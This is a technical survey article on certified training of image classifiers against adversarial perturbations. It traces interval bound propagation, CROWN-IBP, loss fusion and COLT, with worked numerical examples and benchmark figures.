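# Certified training of neural networks: from interval bound propagation to SABR and TAPS, and why progress stalled

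## What certified training tries to prove

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a program can then prove that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. The proof covers every change within a stated limit, including changes that nobody has tried. These methods date from 2018. By 2026 they had given guarantees for images of up to 64×64 pixels, but none for the larger photographs that ordinary vision systems process.

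### Adversarial examples

Certified training addresses a weakness that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made networks misclassify images by adding changes that a person would hardly notice, which they found by searching for changes that increased the network's prediction error. A different network, trained on a different part of the data, also misclassified the altered images. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

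Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the weighted sums that make up much of a neural network. Suppose a sum has n input values and weights of average size m. If every input shifts by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum changes by εmn. The change therefore grows with n, even though each input moves only by ε. A 224×224 photograph has 150,528 input values, 192 times as many as a 28×28 picture of a handwritten digit, so with weights of the same average size the same ε can change the sum 192 times as much. Random noise does much less harm because its effects on the sum mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph. After the network's rescaling of the pixels, that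 corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

### The ball and the margin

A proof needs an exact statement of which changes it covers. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ ball around an image x, the set of all images x′ in which no value differs from the original by more than the perturbation radius ε:

B(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. (The ℓ2 ball, which some rival methods use, instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes.) The ball contains too many images to check one by one. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, and at ε = 2/255 each can take five settings unless it is already close to 0 or 1, which gives up to about 10²¹⁴⁷ images around a single original.

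A classifier gives every class a raw score, or logit, and answers with the highest. For an image of class y, the logit margin against a rival class i is the score of the true class minus the score of the rival:

zᵢ(x′) = f(x′)ᵧ − f(x′)ᵢ

The network's answer is right when all the margins are positive. A certificate proves that the smallest value of each margin over the ball is positive, so the answer is right everywhere in the ball. With ten classes, each image has nine such minimums to check.

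### Robust training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. The standard one is the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the margins:

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(−zᵢ)), summed over the rival classes

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave robust training the form that the field still uses. With θ for the weights, the task is to find

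min over θ of the average, over the training images, of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, the highest loss over all images in the ball. Finding it means attacking the network, and the outer minimization is training against that attack. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training has to use a lower or upper bound instead.

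Adversarial training uses a substitute from below. An attack looks for a bad image in the ball, and the network trains on what the attack finds. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack. It starts at a random point in the ball and repeats one update:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel value. The update moves every value by a step α in that direction, and the projection Π returns any value that has left the ball. The final image lies in the ball, so its loss cannot exceed the worst case, but it may be well below it. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

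Certified training uses a substitute from above. A bounding method computes, for each margin, a number that the margin cannot fall below anywhere in the ball, and training puts these numbers into the loss in place of the margins themselves. The loss rises whenever a margin falls, so the result is at least the worst-case loss:

loss at the attacked image ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from the bounds

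Even with perfect bounds on each margin, the right-hand side could somewhat overestimate the left, because different rival classes may come closest at different points in the ball. But a low enough value on the right-hand side certifies the image. If the loss computed from the bounds is below ln 2, about 0.693, every exp(−zᵢ) in the sum is below 1, so every margin is positive across the whole ball.

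### Why exact checking is hard

Most networks in this line of work use the ReLU, which returns a positive input unchanged and returns 0 for a negative one. If we fix whether each ReLU is on or off, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming quickly finds its smallest margin. But the number of on/off combinations may double with each unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input can be positive or negative within the ball. ReLUs whose input keeps the same sign over the whole ball add no combinations.

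Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast in the worst case. Their proof translates a standard member of that class, 3-SAT, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false statements to hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes for each clause

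1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This equals 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the results, and some input makes the total equal the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. A program that could always find such an input quickly, or rule it out, would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Certifying robustness is the same kind of problem, because it means proving that no violating input exists.

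The original proof had an error. The inputs of a network are real numbers, so Katz and colleagues added a unit meant to hold each one near 0 or 1. It computes max(0, γ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + γ) for a tiny γ, and the proof requires the result to be between 0 and γ. An input of 0.5 gives 0 and passes, and setting every input to 0.5 then satisfies every clause of every formula. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired this step and another one. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and that it becomes tractable when the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs and doesn't require depth. However, NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and Reluplex, the program Katz and colleagues built, proved several properties of prototype collision-avoidance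 networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs.

### Verifiers, and branch and bound

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a trained network. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes incomplete verifiers, which can prove only some true properties, from complete ones, which can settle every case given enough time. An attack such as PGD can refute robustness but never prove it, so it is neither kind of verifier.

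Their toy network shows the difference. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂). The output is y = −a − b, and the task is to prove that y stays above −5. This is true because y equals −|x₁ + x₂|, which is never below −4. An incomplete verifier that bounds each unit separately, as interval arithmetic does, finds that a and b each lie between 0 and 4 and can conclude only that y is at least −8. That bound is correct, but it allows a = 4 and b = 4 together, which no input produces. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which the smallest margin of a small network is 0.3 but the interval bound on it is −0.6, so the bound can't prove that the network is robust even though it is.

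Branch and bound, the usual method of complete verifiers, splits the problem into cases. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then b = 0 and y ≥ −4. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then a = 0 and again y ≥ −4. These cases cover all inputs, so the proof is done. On a real network, the verifier keeps a list of open cases. It repeatedly takes one, splits it into two by fixing an unstable ReLU on or off, and computes a lower bound on the margin in each. It then drops any case whose bound is positive. The verifier stops when the list is empty, which completes the proof, or when it finds an actual input with a negative margin, which is an adversarial example.

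Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed. In the toy network, a is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b is at most (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and gives a + b ≤ 4, so y is at least −4 without any splitting. The strongest current tools use linear bounds like these and branch on what remains. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN in first place. This tool passes linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor and combines them with branch and bound. The number of cases can still become very large, so users set a time limit, and an image that exceeds it counts as unproved.

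### The test beds and the three accuracies

Papers on certified training report results on a few image datasets, which differ mainly in the number of input values and classes.

| Dataset | Image size | Input values | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 |
| TinyImageNet | 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 200 |
| ImageNet64 | 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 1,000 |
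| ImageNet | 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 |

Radii can be much larger on MNIST than on the other datasets because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST, and people can still read the digits easily. The usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on the 64×64 datasets, such as ImageNet64, which is ImageNet with every image shrunk to that size.

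Three figures describe a network's performance. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Empirical robustness is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the classification is correct throughout the perturbation ball. On the same test images, the true share of robust images lies between certified accuracy and empirical robustness. A stronger attack can lower empirical robustness, and a stronger verifier can raise certified accuracy, without any change to the network.

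### Why attack-trained networks resist proof

For networks trained only against attacks, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be very large. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained four such networks with PGD to serve as teachers for others. He evaluated them with AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and with a branch-and-bound verifier. The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images because verifying these networks is so slow.

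| Dataset and radius | Standard accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified (first 500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |

In the first row, the clearest case, the network withstands the attacks on nearly three quarters of the test images, but the verifier could certify only six images out of 500. Most of the rest are probably robust, but nobody can tell which. TinyImageNet is the exception, and its small radius cannot fully explain why, since the ImageNet64 teacher has the same radius and no certificates.

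The architecture is not the cause either. De Palma also trained a network of the same design for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a certified loss and some guidance from the teacher. It reached 64.4% certified accuracy on the same 500 images, with 81.55% standard accuracy and 70.71% under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy was more than fifty times that of the earlier network, while standard accuracy was about seven points lower and accuracy under attack less than three points lower.

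Adversarial and certified training differ in how they treat the inside of the network. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, illustrates this. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the tool takes a network and a property and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function, but stable ReLUs become unstable. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove. An adversarial loss depends only on the network's outputs at particular images, so it is the same for both versions, and training on it does not favor the one that a verifier can handle. A loss computed from bounds depends on the range of every unit, so it can differ between the two versions. Lowering it therefore pushes the weights towards networks whose robustness a program can check.

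## 2018 to 2019: interval bounds outperform more precise ones

Training on a loss computed from bounds requires new bounds and their gradients for every image at every step, because the weights keep changing. Complete verifiers were far too slow for this, so the first methods that trained deep networks on bounds used relaxations. Early results suggested that a tighter relaxation would produce a better network, but within a year interval bounds, the loosest relaxation in use, had the best results on most of the standard tests.

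### Linear bounds and their cost

Two papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018 opened this line of work. In the first, Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, relaxed each unstable ReLU to a triangle. Suppose the input v of a ReLU lies between a lower limit l < 0 and an upper limit u > 0. Its output w then satisfies

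w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

The last condition is the straight line that bounded a and b in the toy network above, where l was −4 and u was 4. All these conditions are linear, so finding the smallest margin they allow is a linear program. Solving one for every training image and rival class would take far too long. But every linear program has a companion problem called its dual, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the smallest margin. Wong and Kolter picked a permitted solution that a single backward pass through the network can compute, though it might not give the tightest bound.

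The pass starts at the margin and works back to the input. It multiplies by the weights of each layer. At each ReLU it multiplies by 1 if the unit is on throughout the ball, by 0 if it is off, and by u/(u − l) if it is unstable. This gives a coefficient cⱼ for every input value and a constant d, which includes a deduction for unstable units. The bound is

margin ≥ c·x + d − ε·Σ|cⱼ|

Each input value ends up with one coefficient, so if a pixel raises the margin along one path and lowers it along another, the two effects cancel before the formula takes absolute values.

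The method takes a lot of computation because it needs l and u for every ReLU in the network. Wong and Kolter computed them layer by layer with the same procedure, which takes one pass for every input value and another for every unstable ReLU. They called this "completely infeasible" for full-size photographs, which have 150,528 input values. Even on MNIST, a small convolutional network took about five hours to train on one graphics card, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Its verified error at a radius of 0.1 was 5.82%. (Verified error is the share of test images without a certificate, or 100% minus certified accuracy.) The only other bound at the time was 35%, from a method limited to two-layer networks.

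*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) removed much of the computation by estimating Σ|cⱼ| during training. The method sends 50 vectors of random numbers from the Cauchy distribution through the network and takes the median absolute value of the results. A sum of Cauchy random numbers weighted by cⱼ has a median absolute value of exactly Σ|cⱼ|, so the median over 50 such sums is close to it. Computation then grew in proportion to the size of the network instead of with its square. The exact bound was still practical to compute for the final test, which doesn't require storing gradients.

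This made it possible to train on CIFAR-10, where a residual network with 107,496 hidden units reached a verified error of 46.11% at 2/255 and 78.22% at 8/255, although each pass over the training images took 28 minutes. Larger networks were not reliably better. At 8/255, a convolutional network with 62,464 hidden units had a verified error of 83.43%, worse than the 79.25% of one with a tenth as many. Wong and colleagues attributed this to the term ε·Σ|cⱼ|, which penalizes weights so heavily that many of them become zero. To address this, they trained cascades, in which each new network handles only the images that the earlier ones could not certify. A cascade lowered the verified error at 8/255 to 70.95%.

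### Boxes and other shapes

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) applied abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs, to neural network training. The analyst runs a program on a simple shape that encloses many inputs at once, and each step produces a new shape that encloses every possible result. The paper's system, DiffAI, does this with a neural network and uses the gradients of the final shape for training. It offers several kinds of shape, which trade precision against speed. The simplest is a box, which gives each value its own interval. A zonotope is more precise because different values can share terms, which preserves some of the dependence between them. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) extended DiffAI to much deeper networks, including ResNet-34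 and DenseNet-100.

### Interval bound propagation

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind returned to interval bounds. Interval arithmetic dates back at least to the 1950s, and they acknowledged that Mirman and colleagues had already trained with it. They reported that using it naively made training unstable, and they introduced a set of changes that made it work.

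Interval bound propagation (IBP) describes the possible values of each unit by a centre μ and a radius r. For the input, the centre is the image and every radius is ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The signs don't matter for the radius because, in the worst case, each input moves in whichever direction pushes the sum further. The limits of each unit are then μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so its output limits are simply the ReLU of its input limits:

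l′ = max(0, l), u′ = max(0, u)

The program converts l′ and u′ back to a centre (l′ + u′)/2 and a radius (u′ − l′)/2, then goes on to the next layer. The whole process takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

### A worked example

Take an "image" with two pixels, x = (1, 0), and ε = 0.5, so that x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. The network has two hidden units,

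h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and its margin is h₁ − h₂ + 1.5. Neither sum falls below 0 anywhere in the ball, so both ReLUs return their inputs unchanged and the margin is

(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 1.5 = 2x₂ + 1.5

This is smallest at x₂ = −0.5, where it equals 0.5. The network is robust around this image.

For IBP, the input has centre (1, 0) and radius (0.5, 0.5). Both hidden units have centre 1 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so they lie between 0 and 2. The ReLUs do not change these limits. The margin has centre 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5 and radius 1 + 1 = 2. Its lower limit is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so IBP does not prove robustness.

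With both units between 0 and 2, a margin of −0.5 requires h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2 at the same time. Any input that gives both has x₂ ≤ −1, but x₂ never falls below −0.5 in the ball. Each limit is correct on its own, but they occur at different images: h₁ equals 0 at (0.5, −0.5), and h₂ equals 2 at (1.5, −0.5). After the first layer, IBP keeps only one interval per unit, which contains no information about the pixels the units share.

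IBP's error comes entirely from x₁. This pixel adds the same amount to both units, so it has no effect on the margin. IBP still adds 0.5 to each unit's radius for x₁ and then sums the radii, which lowers the bound by 1. Wong and Kolter's method gives x₁ a coefficient of 1 − 1 = 0 and x₂ a coefficient of 2. Its bound is 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, which is exact.

The same kind of error can arise in the last layer. Suppose the margin in the example is the difference between two scores, h₁ + h₂ + 1.5 for the true class and 2h₂ for another class. Bounding the scores separately gives at least 1.5 for the first and at most 4 for the second, so the lower bound on the margin is −2.5. Subtracting the weights of the two scores first gives h₁ − h₂ + 1.5 again, and the lower bound is −0.5. Gowal and colleagues removed this error by merging the last layer with the margin and stopping the interval computation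 one layer earlier.

### The loss and the schedule

Gowal and colleagues turned the bounds into a loss by applying ordinary cross-entropy to worst-case scores, giving the true class the lowest score the bounds allow and every other class the highest. With the merged last layer, the lower limits on the margins take the place of these scores. In the example, the loss at the image itself is ln(1 + e^−1.5) = 0.20, and the true worst-case loss is 0.47. The interval bound gives a loss of 0.97, and the image would count as certified only if this were below 0.69.

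The training loss is a mixture of the ordinary and the certified loss:

κ · L(scores at the image) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case scores)

Training on the full certified loss from the first step fails because the intervals grow from layer to layer. A unit that adds up 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1 has a radius ten times that of its inputs, and several such layers make the bounds useless. So ε starts at 0, where the two parts of the loss are identical, and rises slowly to its final value. Over the same period κ falls from 1 to, usually, 1/2, which raises the weight on the certified loss from 0 to 1/2.

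The supplement to *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* (2018) gives the training schedules. On MNIST, training took 60,000 steps. The first 2,000 were ordinary training. Over the next 10,000, ε rose linearly from 0 to its final value (for example, 0.4), while κ fell linearly from 1 to its final value (for example, 1/2). The final ε can exceed the test radius. Gowal and colleagues trained at 0.4 for the MNIST network they tested at 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 they trained at radii 10% above the target.

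They also measured what each change contributed, on MNIST at the very large radius of 0.4. Without the gradual increase in ε, no network got beyond 11.35% accuracy, the score for answering "1" for every image. With the increase, the smallest network had a median verified error of 30.09% over ten runs. Merging the last layer and replacing the loss from earlier work with cross-entropy lowered this to 24.94%. The same two changes mattered less for the largest network, lowering its error from 18.32% to 16.33%.

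### What interval bounds achieved

The same team presented the work in 2019 under a new title, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*. They used a complete verifier for the final figures, limited to ten minutes per image. The table compares IBP with the best earlier results for a single network.

| Dataset and radius | Best earlier verified error | IBP verified error | IBP standard error |
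|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% | 1.06% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 1.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% | 29.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 50.51% |

The gains at the larger radii are big, but the choice of baselines exaggerates them somewhat. The 19.32% on MNIST came from Xiao and colleagues, who had trained networks to have few unstable ReLUs. DiffAI had already reported 18.0%, but only on 500 test images, and Gowal and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because the two teams scaled the images differently. The 78.22% on CIFAR-10 came from Wong and colleagues, whose cascade had reached 70.95%. Another DeepMind method had reached 73.33% at a slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255. IBP still beat all of these results.

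IBP did better partly because it was faster. On the smallest MNIST network, a pass over the training images took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and 2 minutes with the method of Wong and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues could therefore train a network with 230,000 hidden units, which was too large for the slower method. They also trained a still larger one on ImageNet64, though only about 6% of the images could be certified. The speed also allowed longer training. They trained their best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 for 3,200 passes over the training set on 32 of Google's TPU chips. A run of 350 passes ended with a certified error of 71.70%, nearly four points higher than the long run.

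Size and training time do not explain everything, however. The supplement also gives verified errors on CIFAR-10 for the two network sizes that both methods could handle:

| CIFAR-10 radius | Network | Wong and colleagues | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | small | 52.75% | 56.43% |
| 2/255 | medium | 46.59% | 54.78% |
| 8/255 | small | 79.25% | 72.93% |
| 8/255 | medium | 83.43% | 72.33% |

At 8/255, IBP outperforms the older method at equal network size, by 11 points on the medium network. At 2/255, it does worse at equal size, by 8 points on the medium network, and comes close to the older method only with the large network. So the claim that loose bounds train better held for large radii but not for small ones. Certified accuracy at 2/255 has since risen from about 50% with IBP to 64.4% with De Palma's network in 2026, measured on 500 images.

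IBP did not replace adversarial training as a defence against known attacks. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison at 8/255, IBP had an error of 65.23% under PGD, against 75.95% for an adversarially trained network of the same family, but they noted that this advantage held only for the networks they had tried. The best published adversarially trained network had an error of 52.96% under a weaker form of the attack, compared with 60.1% for IBP.

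The exact verifier also showed why a proof is useful even for small networks. The supplement describes a handwritten 8 and a medium-sized network trained with IBP at a radius of 0.1. Two hundred steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points found no image in the ball that changed the network's answer, but the verifier found one that the network classified as a 2. This image was in a corner of the ball. PGD with a fixed step size can bounce between the edges without reaching a corner, and over much of the ball the gradient did not point toward this one.

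### Why a loose bound became tight

Gowal and colleagues attributed their results to the network adapting during training until the interval bound is no longer loose. The worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose we multiply x₁ by a weight a in both hidden units, so that h₁ = ReLU(a·x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(a·x₁ − x₂), and then reduce a from 1 to 0.

| Weight a on x₁ | Margin at the image | True smallest margin | IBP bound |
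|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The margin at the image, and therefore the ordinary loss, is the same in every row. The true worst-case loss is also the same in the first two rows. But the IBP loss falls from each row to the next, because a smaller weight on x₁ makes the intervals narrower. Gradient descent on this loss therefore reduces a. IBP can already prove robustness at a = 0.5, and its bound is exact at a = 0.

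If the interval bounds on a real trained network were still loose, a complete verifier would certify many images that intervals alone could not. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verified error was 68.44% with intervals alone and 67.96% with the complete verifier. On MNIST at 0.3, the figures were 8.21% and 8.05%. Timeouts in the complete verifier could explain part of this agreement, but not much of it. PGD found actual errors on 65.23% of the CIFAR-10 images, so the interval figure is at most about three points too high. In a small experiment with two input values and 13 training points, Gowal and colleagues also plotted the network's actual possible outputs next to the box that IBP computed. The box was far too large at the start and fitted much more closely after 800 steps.

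The gap between interval bounds and the complete verifier was largest at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where the verified error was 55.88% with intervals alone and 49.98% with the complete verifier. This was also the only setting in which IBP did worse than the method of Wong and colleagues. A small radius adds little to the loss, so training may do too little to make the network's intervals narrow.

Training for tight intervals reduces accuracy. In the example, the network with a = 0 ignores the first pixel, which a real network may need for other images. The CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 misclassified 50.51% of unaltered test images, compared with 16.66% for the same kind of network after ordinary training. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* also reports that the first-layer filters of IBP networks are extremely sparse, with most weights near zero, and concludes that IBP strongly limits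 what a network of a given size can represent. Müller and colleagues later named this excess regularization as the main weakness of IBP. Until 2021, no one explained why more precise bounds had not done better. Gowal and colleagues recommended larger networks. For networks so deep and wide that the intervals explode early in training, they suggested combining IBP with a tighter, slower relaxation in the first stage.

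## 2019 to 2021: tighter bounds and latent attacks are mixed in

Gowal and colleagues had suggested starting with a tighter relaxation and finishing with intervals, and a method that did this appeared in June 2019. In 2020, a team at ETH Zurich instead moved adversarial attacks from the input image into the hidden layers. By the end of 2021, hidden-layer attacks gave better results at the small CIFAR-10 radius, while a better-tuned IBP gave better results at the large one.

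### Slanted lines around a ReLU

Linear bounds enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the input v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

The upper line is the top edge of Wong and Kolter's triangle. The lower line is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. Wong and Kolter gave it the same slope as the upper line, u/(u − l). CROWN, a 2018 verifier that α,β-CROWN builds on, uses α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lines. A stable ReLU needs no lines because it is already linear over the ball.

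As in Wong and Kolter's method, a backward pass from the margin to the input turns these lines into a bound. The pass replaces a unit with its lower line if the unit has a positive weight in the margin, since low values then reduce the margin, and with its upper line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear function of the pixels, whose smallest value over the ball is easy to find.

In the two-pixel example, neither ReLU is unstable at ε = 0.5, so the pass needs no lines and its bound of 0.5 is exact. At ε = 0.625 both ReLUs have inputs between −0.25 and 2.25, so both are unstable. CROWN then puts x₁ + x₂ in place of h₁ and 0.9(x₁ − x₂) + 0.225 in place of h₂, which gives

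margin ≥ 0.1x₁ + 1.9x₂ + 1.275

This is smallest at (0.375, −0.625), where it equals 0.125. The true smallest margin is 0.25, and IBP gives −0.75. Wong and Kolter's lower line does slightly better here, with 0.15, so CROWN's choice of slope is not always the best.

### CROWN-IBP

Like Wong and Kolter's method, CROWN spends most of its computation on finding l and u for every hidden unit. In a network with L layers of n units, this takes about L·n times as long as running the network once. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, avoided nearly all of this with CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals inside the network and linear bounds only for the output. For each training image it works as follows:

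1. IBP runs forward through the network. It gives limits for every unit and a first set of lower bounds on the margins.
2. The program draws the two lines for each ReLU that these limits leave unstable.
3. A backward pass carries the lines from the margins to the input and gives another set of lower bounds on the margins.
4. The program averages the two sets, with weight 1 − β on the IBP bounds and β on the linear ones, and puts the averages into the cross-entropy loss. It mixes this with the ordinary loss, as Gowal and colleagues did.

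An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the certified part of the loss is still at least the worst-case loss. Normally β falls from 1 to 0 while ε grows to its final value. The linear bounds are therefore used mainly early in training, when the interval bounds are loosest, and training ends with plain IBP.

Zhang and colleagues phased out the linear bounds because these seemed to hold the network back at large radii. They trained a four-layer MNIST network while ε rose from 0 to 0.3. With Wong and colleagues' method, the second layer's weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they shrank while the verified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the error stayed fairly steady. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that linear bounds regularize too strongly at large radii, which describes the problem more than it explains it.

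They also found that usually tighter bounds can give worse results on a network trained with intervals. A small CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at 8/255 had a verified error of 73.34% with intervals, 82.68% with CROWN and 91.44% with Wong and Kolter's bounds. This is possible because linear bounds are not tighter at every unit. If a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1.5, CROWN's lower line has slope 1 and allows an output of −1, whereas the interval's lower bound is 0.

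At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout training instead of fading to IBP. Their network reached 71.5% standard and 54.0% certified accuracy, compared with 70.2% and 44.1% for Gowal and colleagues' network when certified with interval bounds. At 8/255, Zhang and colleagues faded to IBP and reached 46.0% and 33.1%.

Zhang and colleagues' paper also corrects the IBP result at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues told them that the network with a verified error of 68.44% under intervals had needed an extra adversarial training loss. Without it, the verified error was 73.52% with intervals and 72.91% with a complete verifier. By these figures, plain IBP still beat the earlier single networks at this radius, but not Wong and colleagues' cascade, at 70.95%. In Zhang and colleagues' own runs, the best IBP network reached 70.81%, nearly four points worse than CROWN-IBP.

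### Loss fusion and auto_LiRPA

CROWN-IBP's backward pass carries a separate set of coefficients for every class, so its computation grows with the number of classes. This is tolerable with the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 but not with the 200 of TinyImageNet. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) removed this dependence with a technique called loss fusion.

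The cross-entropy loss is ln S, where S = 1 + Σ exp(−zᵢ). Loss fusion bounds S itself instead of bounding each margin zᵢ. The exponential curve bends upwards, so between any two points it lies below the straight line that joins them. Replacing each exponential with the line between its values at the margin's lower and upper limits therefore gives an upper bound on S, which is a weighted sum of the margins plus a constant. Because this sum is a single number, one set of coefficients is enough to bound it in terms of the input.

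Xu and colleagues proved that the fused bound on the loss is never looser than the one obtained by putting the same margin bounds directly into the cross-entropy. It can be tighter because it uses the same image for every term in the sum, whereas separate bounds can use a different worst-case image for each rival class. But these margin bounds come from IBP, and CROWN-IBP without fusion uses tighter ones, so fusion can still loosen the bound on the loss.

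Fusion cut the time that training with linear bounds took for one pass over the CIFAR-10 images from 56 seconds to 33, using a seven-layer convolutional network and four graphics cards. Ordinary training took 12 seconds and IBP took 22. On TinyImageNet, the unfused version ran out of memory, while the fused one took about three times as long as ordinary training. With fusion, the seven-layer network reached 46.3% standard and 33.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 42.1% and 30.4% with IBP. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, where nobody had trained with linear bounds before, a larger network reached 27.8% standard and 15.9% certified accuracy.

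The code came out as a library called auto_LiRPA, named after linear relaxation based perturbation analysis. Until then, researchers had derived linear bounds by hand for each new type of network. The library has a bounding rule for each kind of operation and applies these rules across the network, much as standard training software computes gradients. This lets it bound DenseNets, ResNeXts and transformers without new derivations.

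### COLT: attacks inside the relaxation

IBP, CROWN-IBP and loss fusion all train on a bound. *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) presented COLT, short for convex layerwise adversarial training, which instead trains on attacks within a relaxation of the hidden layers. The relaxation includes values that no image produces, and the proof fails when the later layers misclassify some of them. COLT searches for such values and trains the later layers to classify them correctly.

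COLT trains the network in stages. It begins with ordinary PGD attacks on the image. It then freezes the first layer and computes, for each training image, a shape that contains every output the frozen layer can produce over the perturbation ball. PGD now searches inside this shape, and COLT trains only the remaining layers on the points it finds. COLT then freezes the next layer, computes a new shape for its outputs, and repeats the process.

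The shapes are zonotopes. Every point in a zonotope has the form a + Ae, where a is the centre, A is a matrix and e is any list of numbers between −1 and 1. In the two-pixel example at ε = 0.5, e₁ and e₂ describe how far each pixel has moved, and the hidden units are

h₁ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, h₂ = 1 + 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂

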